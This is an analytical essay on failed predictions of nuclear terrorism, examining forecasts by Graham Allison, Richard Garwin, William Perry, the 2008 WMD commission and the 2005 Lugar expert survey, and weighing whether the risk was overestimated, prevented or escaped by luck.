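# Predictions of nuclear terrorism that did not come true, and how analysts explained it

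## What was predicted, and the three explanations for why it did not happen

Nuclear terrorism, in the strict sense, is the explosion by a non-state group of a device with a nuclear yield. No group has ever done this. From the mid-1990s, and especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001, prominent American officials and scholars warned that terrorists would probably, or quite possibly, set off a nuclear bomb within about ten years. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* tabulates estimates ranging from under 1 percent in ten years, by the physicist David Albright, to 10 to 20 percent every year, by the physicist Richard Garwin. Every ten-year period that began in the 2000s has ended without an attack.

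Officials use the term more broadly. According to UN Geneva's *Nuclear terror threat ‘has never been so high’* (2026), there is no strict definition, and an attack could involve anything from a dirty bomb or a strike on a nuclear power plant to a stolen weapon or an improvised nuclear device. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material, without a nuclear explosion. An improvised nuclear device is a crude nuclear bomb that a group builds from stolen or bought material. The World Economic Forum's *Is fear of nuclear terrorism distracting us from more realistic threats?* (2018) defines the term so broadly that it includes the mere threat to use nuclear material.

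The forecasts were about nuclear explosions, so a dirty bomb would not fulfil them. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, made the best-known of the predictions in a 2004 book. In a later article, *Nuclear Terrorism* (2018), he treated a dirty bomb as a question of when rather than if, because hospitals and laboratories hold so much radioactive material, but he put the odds of a nuclear explosion at only slightly better than even. Whether a theft of uranium is a step towards a nuclear bomb depends on the kind of uranium taken, and this applies to the 133 tablets containing uranium dioxide that, according to UN Geneva, Tajikistan reported stolen in 2021.

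### Why everything turns on the material

A nuclear bomb requires weapons-usable material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which is about 90 percent in weapons-grade uranium. Many research reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a chemical plant has to separate it out before it can go into a weapon. Twenty-two countries hold at least one of these materials, according to Roecker (2025) in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that campaigns for better protection of these stocks.

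In a talk in New York in November 2004, transcribed in *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison and Myers 2004), Allison argued that a terrorist group would have to get its highly enriched uranium or plutonium from a government's stock. Neither material exists in nature, and producing either takes a plant that costs billions of dollars, about a decade of work and an effort too big to hide easily. Iran, with a state's resources, had by then been trying for some eighteen years. The stock is large but finite, and governments know how to lock things up; the United States, for example, loses no gold from Fort Knox. A government that wants to prevent the worst kind of terrorism can therefore concentrate on guarding this material, whereas truck bombs and shootings have no comparable chokepoint.

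John Mueller, a political scientist and the most persistent sceptic about these forecasts, agrees that stateless groups cannot manufacture the uranium themselves. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, he considers three other ways a group could get a bomb: a friendly government could hand over a finished one, the group could steal or buy one, or it could obtain the material and build its own. He notes that most leading experts think the last is the most likely.

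Allison held that once a group had the material, the remaining work of making a bomb was "rather straightforward". Mueller quotes weapons specialists who disagree. One of them, Stephen Younger, a former head of weapons research at Los Alamos, the American nuclear laboratory, called the idea that a terrorist group working in isolation could build one "far-fetched at best". Much of the gap between the high and low forecasts comes from this disagreement and another about how hard it is to steal the material without being caught.

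### From the Soviet collapse to the 2004 debate

Mueller traces the fear of a smuggled atomic bomb to 1946, a year after the first ones were built. That year J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built them, said that three or four men could destroy New York if they could bring in the parts.

The break-up of the Soviet Union turned an old worry into a subject for policy. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that several thousand Soviet warheads were in republics that had asserted their independence, and that American officials feared the weapons could fall into the wrong hands or figure in a civil conflict. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* gives the count for later that year.

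On 15 December 1991 the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, said on *Meet the Press* that the Soviets might have roughly 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons. If they did an excellent job and kept control of 99 percent, he said, that would still leave "as many as 250 that they were not able to control". The remark has long been treated as a prediction. The National Security Archive introduces it as one, and Allison calls it fatalistic. But the 99 percent was an assumption, and Cheney did not estimate how well the Soviets would actually do. His calculation shows only that with so many weapons, even a high success rate could leave many uncontrolled. Forecasts from the next decade were also treated as unconditional, though several held only if governments did no more than they were already doing.

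As far as anyone knows, no warhead leaked, and the Archive gives much of the credit to the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Attention moved to the uranium and plutonium. Sam Nunn, who wrote the law with Richard Lugar when both were senators and later became co-chair of NTI, said in a broadcast that about half of the Russian stockpile had reached some acceptable level of security (NTI has posted the transcript). In 1995 Allison had warned that without a determined programme, Americans should expect acts of nuclear terrorism before the end of the decade.

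The group behind the September 2001 attacks plainly wanted mass casualties. Some months later an al-Qaeda spokesman claimed the right to kill four million Americans. Allison took the figure seriously. He calculated in his New York talk that killing that many people would take about 1,400 attacks on the scale of 11 September, so a group that meant what it said would have to look for something more destructive than hijacked aircraft.

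On Allison's account, a month to the day after the September 11 attacks, the director of the CIA told President Bush that an agent code-named Dragonfire had reported that al-Qaeda had a small nuclear bomb from the old Soviet arsenal, and that it was already in New York. Nobody in the room could rule it out. Vice President Cheney left Washington with several hundred officials so that some of the government would survive an explosion there. Department of Energy scientists quietly searched New York until, according to HSToday, the CIA learned that its initial report was wrong. Allison concluded that nothing in science or logic had allowed officials to dismiss the report. That is true, but it tells us little about how likely an attack was, since officials cannot rule out a great many events that never come close to happening. Senior officials nonetheless continued to fear nuclear terrorism for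 years.

The prediction reached the public during the 2004 presidential election. In his book, published that year, Allison judged an attack within ten years more likely than not. On 30 September, in the first debate between George W. Bush and John Kerry, the moderator, Jim Lehrer, asked what was the single most serious threat to the national security of the United States. Allison has since said that both men answered "nuclear terrorism", and HSToday repeats this, but the official transcript in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2004) differs slightly. Kerry said "nuclear proliferation" and talked about more than 600 tons of unsecured material in the former Soviet Union, which he said would take thirteen years to secure at the current pace and which he would secure in four. Bush named weapons of mass destruction "in the hands of a terrorist network", which also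 covers chemical and biological weapons. The two answers overlapped on the threat of terrorists with a nuclear bomb, but neither candidate put a probability on it.

### How yearly odds add up

Allison's book claimed that nuclear terrorism was inevitable on the current path but also preventable. Critics said that it could not be both. Allison credits the investor Warren Buffett, whose companies include large reinsurers, with the arithmetic he used to answer them.

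If the probability of an attack is p every year, the chance of getting through one year without an attack is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one attack in those n years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. The calculation covers only "at least one" attack because, as Scouras points out, the first explosion and the reaction to it would change the odds of a second.

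Allison printed two charts. In the first, the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, which makes the chance of at least one attack in 50 years 99.5 percent. In the second, it is 1 percent a year, which leaves a 60.5 percent chance of no attack in 50 years. An attack can therefore fairly be called inevitable at the first rate and preventable at the second. Allison attributes the argument to Buffett, though he writes in his notes that researchers at the Belfer Center, his own institute at Harvard, made the charts in December 2003.

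Warren Buffett told his company's annual meeting in May 2002 that a major nuclear event in the United States was "virtually a certainty", whether it came in ten minutes or in fifty years (Lawrence Journal-World, *Stock investor Warren Buffett predicts nuclear attack on U.S*). In October he said the risk had to be brought as close to zero as possible (AccessWDUN, 2002). Years later, he wrote in a letter to shareholders that an event with one chance in thirty each year has a 96.6 percent chance of occurring at least once in a century (reprinted in Quartz, *Warren Buffett’s apocalyptic warning*).

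The same formula lets us compare forecasts made in different units. Here are some yearly probabilities and the total probability each implies over time.

| Yearly probability, if constant | At least one attack in 10 years | At least one attack in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 7% | 51.6% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% |

Albright's estimate belongs at or below the top row and Garwin's in the bottom two. Allison's "more likely than not" in a decade works out at about 7 percent a year. The formula can't show which row is right. Any steady risk leads to Buffett's near-certainty if the period is long enough, so a forecast with no end date, like his of May 2002, can never turn out false. But p does not stay steady over fifty years, because governments change their guards and terrorist groups rise and collapse.

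### Overestimated, prevented or lucky

By 2026, more than twenty years had passed since the debate between Bush and Kerry without a terrorist nuclear explosion. That would be expected if the danger had always been small or if governments had removed it in time, but it could also have been luck. Because the absence of an explosion is consistent with all three explanations, choosing among them depends mostly on other evidence.

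One explanation is that forecasters overestimated the risk. Mueller argues that groups that explored the idea of nuclear terrorism found it would take tremendous effort with almost no chance of success, and went back to guns and ordinary explosives. This explanation can be checked against case histories that show which groups tried, what they spent, how far they got and where they got stuck. Models that break the path to a bomb into steps and estimate the odds of each are also relevant, but their results depend on how accurate those estimates are.

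Another explanation is that security measures prevented attacks. Mauro Miedico, who directs the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre, told UN Geneva that the absence of attacks was "partly due to the mechanisms that are currently in place". Allison cites the destruction of al-Qaeda's Afghan headquarters and the removal of all weapons-usable material from more than a dozen countries. If a forecaster predicted an attack unless governments changed course, and they did change course, the absence of an attack does not refute him. Because this explanation protects such a forecast from refutation, it needs independent support from records of thefts and seizures, inspections of how well sites were guarded before and after they received security funding, and signs that a group wanted material and could not get it. An article for the Lowy Institute notes that success in nuclear security means an absence of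 incidents, which makes it hard to keep politicians interested. If the explanation is right, lapses in security should raise the risk of an attack. Roecker thinks attention is at its lowest point in decades, and *Combating Complacency about Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Roth and Tobey, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to better protection is the belief that the threat is minimal and existing measures suffice.

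Another explanation is that the world was lucky. In 2004 Allison thought an attack could already have happened, and said that Americans were "living on borrowed time". In 2018 he was still asking whether they had beaten the odds or changed them. An event with a 51 percent chance fails to occur 49 times in 100, so a single quiet decade is weak evidence against him. Analysts can test the luck explanation by looking for precursors, such as a theft of bomb material that the police stopped by accident, and by calculating how surprising a quiet period of a given length would be at each yearly probability. A Cato Institute guide for policymakers reasons this way about nuclear weapons going off by accident or miscalculation, arguing that seventy years without such an event suggest "something more than luck". The record for nuclear terrorism is shorter if one starts counting in 1991 or 2001, and how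 strongly it counts against a prediction depends greatly on whether the predicted chance was 10 percent a year or 1 percent.

All three explanations could be true at once. Suppose, for illustration, that the true risk in 2004 was 4 percent a year, not the 7 percent Allison's forecast implied, and that better security soon cut it to 2 percent. The chance of twenty years without an attack would then have been about 67 percent. The forecast would have been too high and security would have halved the risk, but the world would still have faced about a one-in-three chance of an attack.

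## Personal forecasts by officials and scholars

Scouras classes the probability estimates of Allison, William Perry, Albright and Garwin as subjective judgements made without formal analysis. In December 2008 a nine-member commission set up by the US Congress made its estimate in much the same way. The table lists these forecasts and a later one by Allison.

| Who and when | Wording | Window and place | Condition | Outcome |
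|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison, 2004 | "more likely than not" | Ten years, to the end of 2014; America or the whole world, depending on the version | Governments do no more than they were doing | No explosion; he lost his bets |
| Perry, a former US defence secretary, 2004 | "an even chance" | Six years in two accounts, ten in another | None reported | No explosion |
| Albright, 2005 | Under 1 percent (figure only) | Ten years | None reported | No explosion, as he expected |
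| Garwin, March 2007 | "maybe 20 percent per year", then "Could be 10 percent" | The next year; American and European cities | None | No explosion |
| US commission, December 2008 | "more likely than not", for any weapon of mass destruction | To the end of 2013; anywhere | Unless the world acts "decisively" and urgently | No nuclear explosion |
| Allison, 2018 | "51 percent or higher" | To the end of 2024; anywhere | None attached to the figure | No explosion |

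A decade without an attack fits Albright's forecast of under 1 percent best, but it was also the likely outcome under a forecast of 20 percent, which implies an 80 percent chance of no attack. Scouras took Albright's figure from a 2005 article in *National Journal* and gives no reasoning for it. Albright did know the subject well. *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (Allison 2009) cites an article he co-wrote in 2003 on a Pakistani charity, two of whose founders were nuclear scientists who met Osama bin Laden to discuss nuclear weapons.

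Perry's forecast comes from Nicholas Kristof's August 2004 column in the *New York Times*, and people who cite it disagree about what Perry predicted. Paul Street, in *An American Hiroshima*, quotes the column as giving an even chance of a strike "within this decade", meaning the next six years. CounterPunch's *A Midtown Hiroshima?* (2004) also gives six years, but places the explosion in the United States. Scouras lists the forecast as 50–50 within the next decade. Even odds work out to about 11 percent a year over six years and about 7 percent a year over ten. The six-year version is probably right, because Allison wrote more than once that Perry thought Allison's estimate too low, and an even chance over ten years would have matched it.

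### Allison's bets and his second forecast

Allison recalled in 2018 that he added a numerical forecast to his book at the urging of referees who read it before publication. They told him that officials would ask how likely an attack was now, and someone joked that people in Washington are moved by disasters that could happen on their watch. His best judgement was that, on the path of 2004 and without significant new preventive action, terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world in the next ten years. In *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, an opinion article published in The Washington Times in April 2008, he stated the condition more strictly, saying that the forecast held if governments stayed "on autopilot, doing no more and no less than they are doing today".

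The phrase "somewhere in the world" may be a later softening of Allison's forecast. Scouras, citing page 15 of the book, records the forecast as an attack "on America", and the notice for Allison's New York talk in 2004 also mentioned an attack on American soil. In 2009 Allison cited the same page for a forecast about "one of the great cities of the world". Allison knew that an attack on America is less probable than an attack anywhere. In a September 2008 interview with the newspaper columnist Trudy Rubin, he described telling officials in the Kremlin that if Chechen terrorists got a bomb in Russia, they would not take it to New York or Washington first. If the book's forecast was about America, it was bolder than the one he later defended.

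Allison also bet $51 of his own money against $49 from sceptical colleagues that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur before 31 December 2014. On those terms, a bettor expects to make money only if he puts the probability above 51 percent. The bets therefore attached a number and a deadline to a loosely worded forecast, which few people who warn of catastrophe do.

The bets were still a poor measure of what anyone believed. CounterPunch describes what seems to be the same offer at a conference of experts, where Kristof bet five dollars that there would be no attack. He joked that he couldn't lose, since a bomb in midtown Manhattan would kill him along with half a million others. A sceptic loses such a bet only if an attack happens, when the money would hardly matter, so his willingness to bet reveals little about the odds he has in mind. The sums were also too small to discourage exaggeration.

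Oddly, Allison's bets also dropped the condition in his forecast, which applied only if governments did not step up their efforts. As he describes the bets, he would lose if no bomb went off, even if better security was the reason. Yet he had argued that a feasible programme could cut the risk to nearly zero. If he gave governments one chance in four of adopting that programme, and the risk on the existing path was 51 percent, the overall chance of an attack would have been about 38 percent, and $51 against $49 would have been a bad bet. So either he thought governments would hardly change course, or he thought the risk on the existing path was well above 51 percent, or the bets were a gesture.

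He wrote that he was happy to lose the bets, but he did not accept that the estimate had been wrong. In its defence, he compared the decade to one toss of a slightly weighted coin. He also listed nine developments since 2004 that had lowered the risk and nine that had raised it. The first list included the campaign against al-Qaeda, the summits on nuclear security and the conversion of research reactors to safer fuel. The second included North Korea's growing stockpile, Pakistan's small battlefield weapons and the spread of technical knowledge. Cooperation between the United States and Russia appeared on both lists because it had helped and then collapsed after Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine.

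Allison did not weight the eighteen items. He concluded that the world was doing more to prevent an attack but falling further behind, and his "gut" feeling was that an attack in the decade beginning in 2015 was more likely than not. This is hard to reconcile with his own list. He called the preventive work since 2004 "extraordinary" and said that it had "prevented the future we feared". If so, the risk in those years should have been lower than he had forecast. If the risk had stayed above even, the work had at best kept pace with new dangers, and the world avoided an attack by luck.

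Allison's new forecast put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world before the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher. He was writing at the end of 2017, when three of the forecast's ten years had already passed without an attack. A 51 percent chance over the remaining seven years required a yearly risk of nearly 10 percent, compared with the 7 percent that his 2004 forecast implied. Taken literally, the new forecast raised his estimate of the yearly risk by about two-fifths, after thirteen years of what he regarded as impressive prevention. He probably did not intend this, and simply gave the second decade the same odds as the first.

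The seven years to 2024 passed without an attack. The forecast should be judged by that date, which Allison introduced with the word "specifically", although his conclusion applied the same odds to "the next decade", which on a generous reading runs to about the end of 2027. Including his 1995 warning of nuclear terrorism before the end of that decade, Allison has given three forecast periods. All three ended without an explosion, though he attached conditions to the first two forecasts.

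In the same article he conceded more to his critics than his high estimate would lead readers to expect. He wrote that after September 2001, anyone offering to bet that the United States would go sixteen years without a terrorist attack killing more than 100 people could have got odds of 1,000 to 1. No such attack came. He doubted whether analysts, including himself, understood the fundamentals of the problem. He thought terrorist groups were weakest in organisational capability, since plenty of people had motives, means and targets, but very few could plan and carry out an attack on the scale of September 2001. Sceptics had been making much the same argument. He therefore needed to explain why a nuclear attack, which is far harder to carry out than a shooting or a truck bombing, was still more likely than not, but his list of worsening conditions mostly concerns materials and motives rather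 than organisational capability.

### Garwin's figure and Lewis's objection

Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, gave his estimate to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives in March 2007. Some writers cite it as 20 percent a year and others as 10 to 20 percent. Both figures come from the same exchange, which Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, reproduced the following month in Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007).

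Garwin gave his estimate while discussing recovery from a nuclear attack. He wanted the country to organise itself so that losing a couple of hundred thousand people would not destroy it politically or economically. He said such an attack was quite likely, "maybe 20 percent per year", counting European cities as well as American ones. When Representative Chet Edwards asked him to repeat the figure, Garwin confirmed that he meant a nuclear explosion, not a dirty bomb, and that he put the probability at 20 percent in the next year. He then added, "Could be 10 percent, not 100 percent." Scouras included that qualification by giving a range of 10 to 20 percent. Allison quoted the testimony in 2008 and 2009, but gave only the 20 percent figure and left out the "maybe".

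Lewis replied that a 20 percent chance each year compounds to nearly 90 percent over ten years and 99 percent over twenty, "a virtual certainty". He took the danger seriously and had co-written a piece on how terrorists might build a bomb, but he would have put the probability ten times lower because the material was evidently hard to get. At 2 percent a year, the chance of an attack is about 18 percent over ten years and 33 percent over twenty, which is still alarming when a city could be lost.

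Compounding alone does not refute Garwin, since a forecaster can believe that a risk of 20 percent a year makes an attack nearly certain over time. Garwin could also have answered that he meant only the next year, but he said "per year", and Lewis's arithmetic shows how much that phrase commits a forecaster to. Estimates of 10 and 20 percent can seem close when someone is answering a question at a hearing. Over ten years, though, the first implies odds of an attack of about two to one, and the second more than eight to one. Lewis's objection therefore depends on his other point, about material, and Garwin's testimony contained nothing to counter it.

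### The 2008 commission

The Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, interviewed more than 250 officials and outside experts in about six months and published *World at Risk* in December 2008. The commission warned in the opening sentence that, unless the world acted decisively and with greater urgency, a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not by the end of 2013. The director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, endorsed the assessment within a month, according to the commission's 2010 report card on the government's progress, *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism*.

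The forecast covered much more than nuclear explosions. Graham and Talent (2008), in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman*, told two Senate committees that it meant a "nuclear, biological, chemical, or radiological" attack, so a dirty bomb would have fulfilled it. Other accounts were narrower, such as the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*, which addressed the likelihood of a successful "nuclear or biological" attack. In every version that compares the two, a biological attack is more likely than a nuclear one.

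The chairmen testified that, according to officials and experts, no terrorist group could yet carry out a biological attack with mass casualties. They thought Al-Qaeda was the only group intent on a nuclear attack against the United States, and that it probably had neither the material nor the expertise. They still considered an attack within five years more likely than not, partly because they believed a group could quickly gain either ability by recruiting a few specialists. Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, told the Arms Control Association for its *WMD Commission Issues Findings* that the prediction depended on a government estimate. Under that estimate, he said, the attack might be a single letter bomb that killed one or several people, or an "extremely unlikely" nuclear attack, or might not happen at all. Graham had already argued that small attacks could matter, since the anthrax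 letters of 2001 killed five people but cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. He may well have been right, but including small attacks makes the forecast nearly useless as an estimate of nuclear terrorism. The commission never said what share of its 50-plus percent was nuclear, beyond indicating that it was the smaller share.

In his 2009 article, Allison cited the commission's "unanimous" judgement alongside Garwin's testimony, Perry's opinion, Buffett's prediction, a model by his Harvard colleague Matthew Bunn that gave 29 percent over ten years, and a poll of experts with the same average. Not all of these were independent of Allison's own estimate. A Belfer Center press release lists him among the commissioners, and Perry was commenting on Allison's estimate. Garwin does seem to have reached his figure on his own. Allison introduced him with the physicist Enrico Fermi's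 remark that Garwin was the only true genius he had ever met, which is good evidence of Garwin's ability as a physicist but little evidence about the recruitment, money and patience of terrorist groups.

Lewis was unimpressed by the report for a different reason. In Arms Control Wonk's *WMD Terrorism Commission Report* (2008), he wrote that a 1965 government report on the spread of nuclear weapons had made an argument in 22 pages and arguably changed American policy. He could not say the same of the commission's report, which was more than a hundred pages long.

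### What Allison and the sceptics disagreed about

Mueller argued that people had exaggerated the nuclear intentions and abilities of groups like al-Qaeda, that the likelihood of a terrorist atomic bomb was "vanishingly small", and that fear of such a bomb had produced harmful policies. Allison replied point by point in his 2009 article.

On motive, Allison cited Brian Jenkins, a leading American student of terrorism. In 1975 Jenkins summed up the expert consensus by saying that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. By 2006 he had reversed himself, writing that many of them now wanted both. Allison added that few people before September 2001 had imagined hijackers using airliners as missiles, and that claims about what is imaginable are about people's minds, not about what is possible. That is a fair objection to dismissing an attack because it sounds fantastic,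 and also to thinking one likely because it is easy to imagine. And if the expert consensus of 1975 was wrong, it is hard to see why the near-unanimity that Allison claimed for the experts of 2009 should count for so much.

To argue that terrorists could build a bomb, Allison relied on an experiment that began when Joe Biden, then a senator, asked the American nuclear weapons laboratories whether they could make a device if they had the nuclear material. All three said yes, and they built a gun-type device, the simplest design, from parts on open sale and without breaking a law. Allison took this as support for the weapons designer Theodore Taylor, who said that with the material in hand, building a bomb is "very easy". The experiment shows that a group would not need secret components. But the builders were professional weapons scientists working in safety, with no police looking for them,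 and the sceptics doubt that amateurs working in hiding could do the same.

Getting a bomb into the United States looked like the easiest step. Asked in 1946 how to detect an atomic bomb in a crate, Oppenheimer answered that he would use a screwdriver, meaning that someone would have to open the crate. Allison noted that about 275 tonnes of cocaine a year reached Mexico on the way to the United States, and that the authorities reported seizing about 36 tonnes, or 13 percent. A group that already had a bomb might therefore have good odds of smuggling it in, and Mueller's "Herculean challenges" seem overstated for this step. This does little to support the overall forecast, however, because if a group has only a small chance of getting the material and making it explode, the total chance stays small even when delivery is certain.

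The remaining dispute is over whether terrorists could get the material and build a bomb, which neither Mueller nor Allison could settle by judgement. Mueller put the chance of success at less than one in a million for each attempt, while Allison put the chance of an attack within a decade at better than even. These estimates are so far apart that the two men must disagree about several of the steps.

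### Warnings that prompt action

Allison's best argument against Mueller concerned President Kennedy's warning in the early 1960s that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Mueller treats this as typical of generations of alarmists. Allison answers that the warning, and Kennedy's refusal to accept such a future, prompted the diplomacy that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. By his count in 2009, 184 countries had renounced the weapons and there were only "eight and one half" nuclear states, with North Korea as the half.

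A warning can help prevent what it warns of, but it is harder to say whether Kennedy's did. Most of the 184 countries could not have built a bomb, so only the restraint of the 40 that Allison says had the technical ability needs explaining, and some of those may never have wanted one. Kennedy also spoke only of a possibility, though Allison goes on to write that Kennedy "predicted" 25 nuclear states. If Kennedy was warning of what might happen, the later record neither confirms his warning nor shows that it failed.

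The same ambiguity makes forecasts of nuclear terrorism hard to prove wrong. If an attack happens, hardly anyone will blame a forecaster who warned of it, whatever governments did. If governments act and no attack happens, the forecaster can say that the warning worked. The absence of an attack counts against the forecast only if governments did nothing, and then only weakly if the forecaster put the chance of an attack slightly above 50 percent. Forecasters also usually judge for themselves whether governments did enough.

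Read literally, Allison's 2004 forecast cannot be tested, because its condition lapsed within months as governments began doing more. In February 2005 Bush and Putin agreed in Bratislava on a plan to improve security at Russian sites by the end of 2008. Allison told Rubin that the plan covered about three-quarters of Russia's weapons and materials, and called it a "huge success". But he did not use it to excuse his forecast. In the same interview he said he was more worried about a nuclear terrorist attack than he had been on 11 September 2001, because al-Qaeda had regrouped in Pakistan, North Korea had material for ten bombs and Pakistan had tripled its nuclear weapons and materials. He also stood by the odds in 2018. This is to his credit, but it undercuts the best excuse for a decade without an attack, which is that governments had changed course.

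The commission tracked whether the condition attached to its forecast was being met, which is rare. In January 2010, fourteen months into the forecast's five-year window, it judged that the risk had continued to grow. By its own account, the world had not acted decisively and the forecast still stood. It praised President Obama's work on nuclear weapons but harshly criticized preparations for biological attack. It also allowed that "fortuitous circumstances" might reduce the risk, and gave as an example the failed attempt to bomb a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day. Because the commissioners could credit either government action or luck if no attack came by the end of 2013, it is hard to see how the absence of an attack would have obliged them to say they had been wrong.

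Forecasts like these would be easier to judge if forecasters gave one probability for inaction and another for a named set of measures, and said beforehand how to tell whether the measures had been carried out. Allison came close in 2004, when he put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack above 50 percent on the existing path and near zero if governments carried out his whole agenda. Governments carried out part of it. He gave no figure for that case until 2018, when he repeated the one he had given for the existing path.

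### When the forecaster wants something done

Allison admitted in 2018 that, on a subject he was passionate about, "I may have slipped from analysis to advocacy." The history of his estimate partly supports this. Referees had pressed him for the number with officials in mind, and the decade it covered was short enough to worry people then in office. When Edwards heard Garwin's 20 percent estimate, he said that if it didn't wake up the country, he didn't know what would. The commissioners went further in their 2010 report card and wrote that plans must assume that what is likely on the current course "WILL occur". That can be a sensible rule for planners, but it overstates the odds, which the commissioners had put at a little over 50 percent.

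None of this shows that the estimates were too high. A person can campaign against a danger because he has honestly judged it to be large, and Allison had worked on the problem since 1991. But advocacy removes a reason to trust the number, because a forecaster who hopes to be wrong risks little by aiming high. He will have warned everyone if the attack comes, and he will be glad if it doesn't. Forecasters who give low estimates risk having told people not to worry before an attack. One might therefore expect personal forecasts to lean high even among careful people. Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on intelligence and terrorism risk, thought the public had heard enough warnings. "It's time to retire the fear card," she said as the commission's report was coming out.

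An estimate that doesn't respond to events is a better sign of trouble. Allison's figure was a little over 50 percent in both 2004 and 2018, despite all the developments he had weighed. Perhaps the changes cancelled out almost exactly. Scouras's explanation is less flattering. He noticed that personal estimates cluster around either 1 percent or 50 percent, which suggests that intuition on this question is very coarse. On that reading, a forecaster who says "51 percent" roughly means "I take this seriously", and one who says "under 1 percent" roughly means "I don't expect it". Scouras also complains that few forecasters give a range. Without one, readers can easily assume that forecasters are surer than they are.

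### Whether the consequences justify the warning

Allison's fallback argument is that the exact odds matter little. In 2009 he wrote that the difference between a 1 percent and a 20 percent likelihood was relatively insignificant in deciding how to respond, and in 2018 that the central point was not whether the odds were 51 percent or 15. He estimated that a bomb at noon near Times Square would kill half a million people. He also cited researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who estimated that an explosion at the port of Long Beach in California would impose more than $3 trillion in immediate indirect costs on the world.

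His own formula, that threat equals likelihood times consequences, does not support his argument here. With a loss of $3 trillion, the expected cost is $30 billion at 1 percent and $600 billion at 20 percent, so a government should be willing to spend far more in the second case. The argument depends on another premise, that the most useful measures are cheap. If spending $1 billion on guarding uranium would halve the risk, the expected saving would be $15 billion even at 1 percent, and a government could justify the spending without settling the dispute between Allison and Mueller.

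The defence therefore covers locks, guards and the removal of uranium from poorly protected sites, but not everything that governments might do in the name of the danger. Mueller's main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he calls an "anti-proliferation war". Allison also thought the invasion a terrible mistake, but denied that nuclear fear had played any significant part in it, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no working link with al-Qaeda. CounterPunch noted in 2004 that the Bush administration had used the growing odds of a nuclear explosion as a reason for going to war. Whatever the president's real motives, anyone can use a frightening estimate to argue for an expensive policy, even one the forecaster would hate.

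Scouras objects to multiplying probability by consequences when the subject is nuclear war, because a very unlikely disaster with enormous consequences and a fairly likely one with smaller consequences can have the same product but may call for quite different policies. Officials also have to divide money and attention between the threats of nuclear and biological attack, so it matters a great deal whether the chance of a nuclear attack is 51 percent or 15. The 2008 commission thought a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one, and in 2010 it called the country's inability to respond quickly to a biological attack the most significant failure it had found.

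## The 2005 Lugar survey and later expert surveys

One person's forecast may reflect temperament as much as knowledge, so it helps to ask many people the same question. In late 2004 Senator Richard Lugar, of the Nunn-Lugar law, who by then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in nuclear proliferation and national security. He hoped for at least 50 replies and got 85, partly by telephoning some of the people himself.

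*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) listed the respondents by name but did not attribute individual answers. They included Nunn, Allison, a former CIA director and two former defence secretaries. When Allison cited an average of expert opinion in 2009 to support his estimate, his own answer was probably a small part of that average. Lugar recruited from the right and the left and sent several dozen questionnaires abroad, but he left out officials then serving in the administration. He warned that the study was "not meant to be a scientific poll of the entire national security community". Dan Diller, an aide who helped organise it, later compared it to a hearing, at which a senator calls witnesses he respects.

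### The nuclear answers

Two of the 21 questions asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world". For the next five years, the median answer was 10 percent and the mean 16.4 percent. For the next ten, they were 20 percent and 29.2 percent. The two means are roughly consistent with a steady risk, under which a 16.4 percent chance over five years becomes about 30 percent over ten.

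The means are higher than the medians because a few very high answers raise them. Four of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question put the risk at 100 percent, and without them the mean would have been about 25 percent. Only one respondent put the risk at zero.

Lugar's question covered any nuclear attack, by a state or by terrorists. He asked separately which of the two was more likely to be responsible if an attack happened, and 67 of the 85 respondents (79 percent) chose terrorists. The 79 percent is a share of respondents, so multiplying it by the average estimate of 29.2 percent doesn't give the probability of nuclear terrorism. Someone who thought terrorists accounted for 51 percent of the risk would have given the same answer as someone who thought they accounted for 99 percent. A respondent who gave the median estimate of 20 percent and chose terrorists could have put the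 probability of nuclear terrorism anywhere from 10 to 20 percent.

Of 82 respondents, 45 thought terrorists were more likely to build a bomb from stolen or bought material, and 37 thought they were more likely to acquire a working weapon. Mueller's remark that most leading experts expect a group to build its own bomb is only narrowly true of this sample. About three-quarters of respondents included a black-market purchase in their answer on the most likely source, and fewer than a tenth thought the single most likely route was a government handing over a weapon or material.

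### Scoring the ten-year forecast

Forecasters grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), and a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. No nuclear attack took place in the ten years after the survey, so the mean forecast of 29.2 percent scores 0.292², or about 0.085, and the median forecast of 20 percent scores 0.04.

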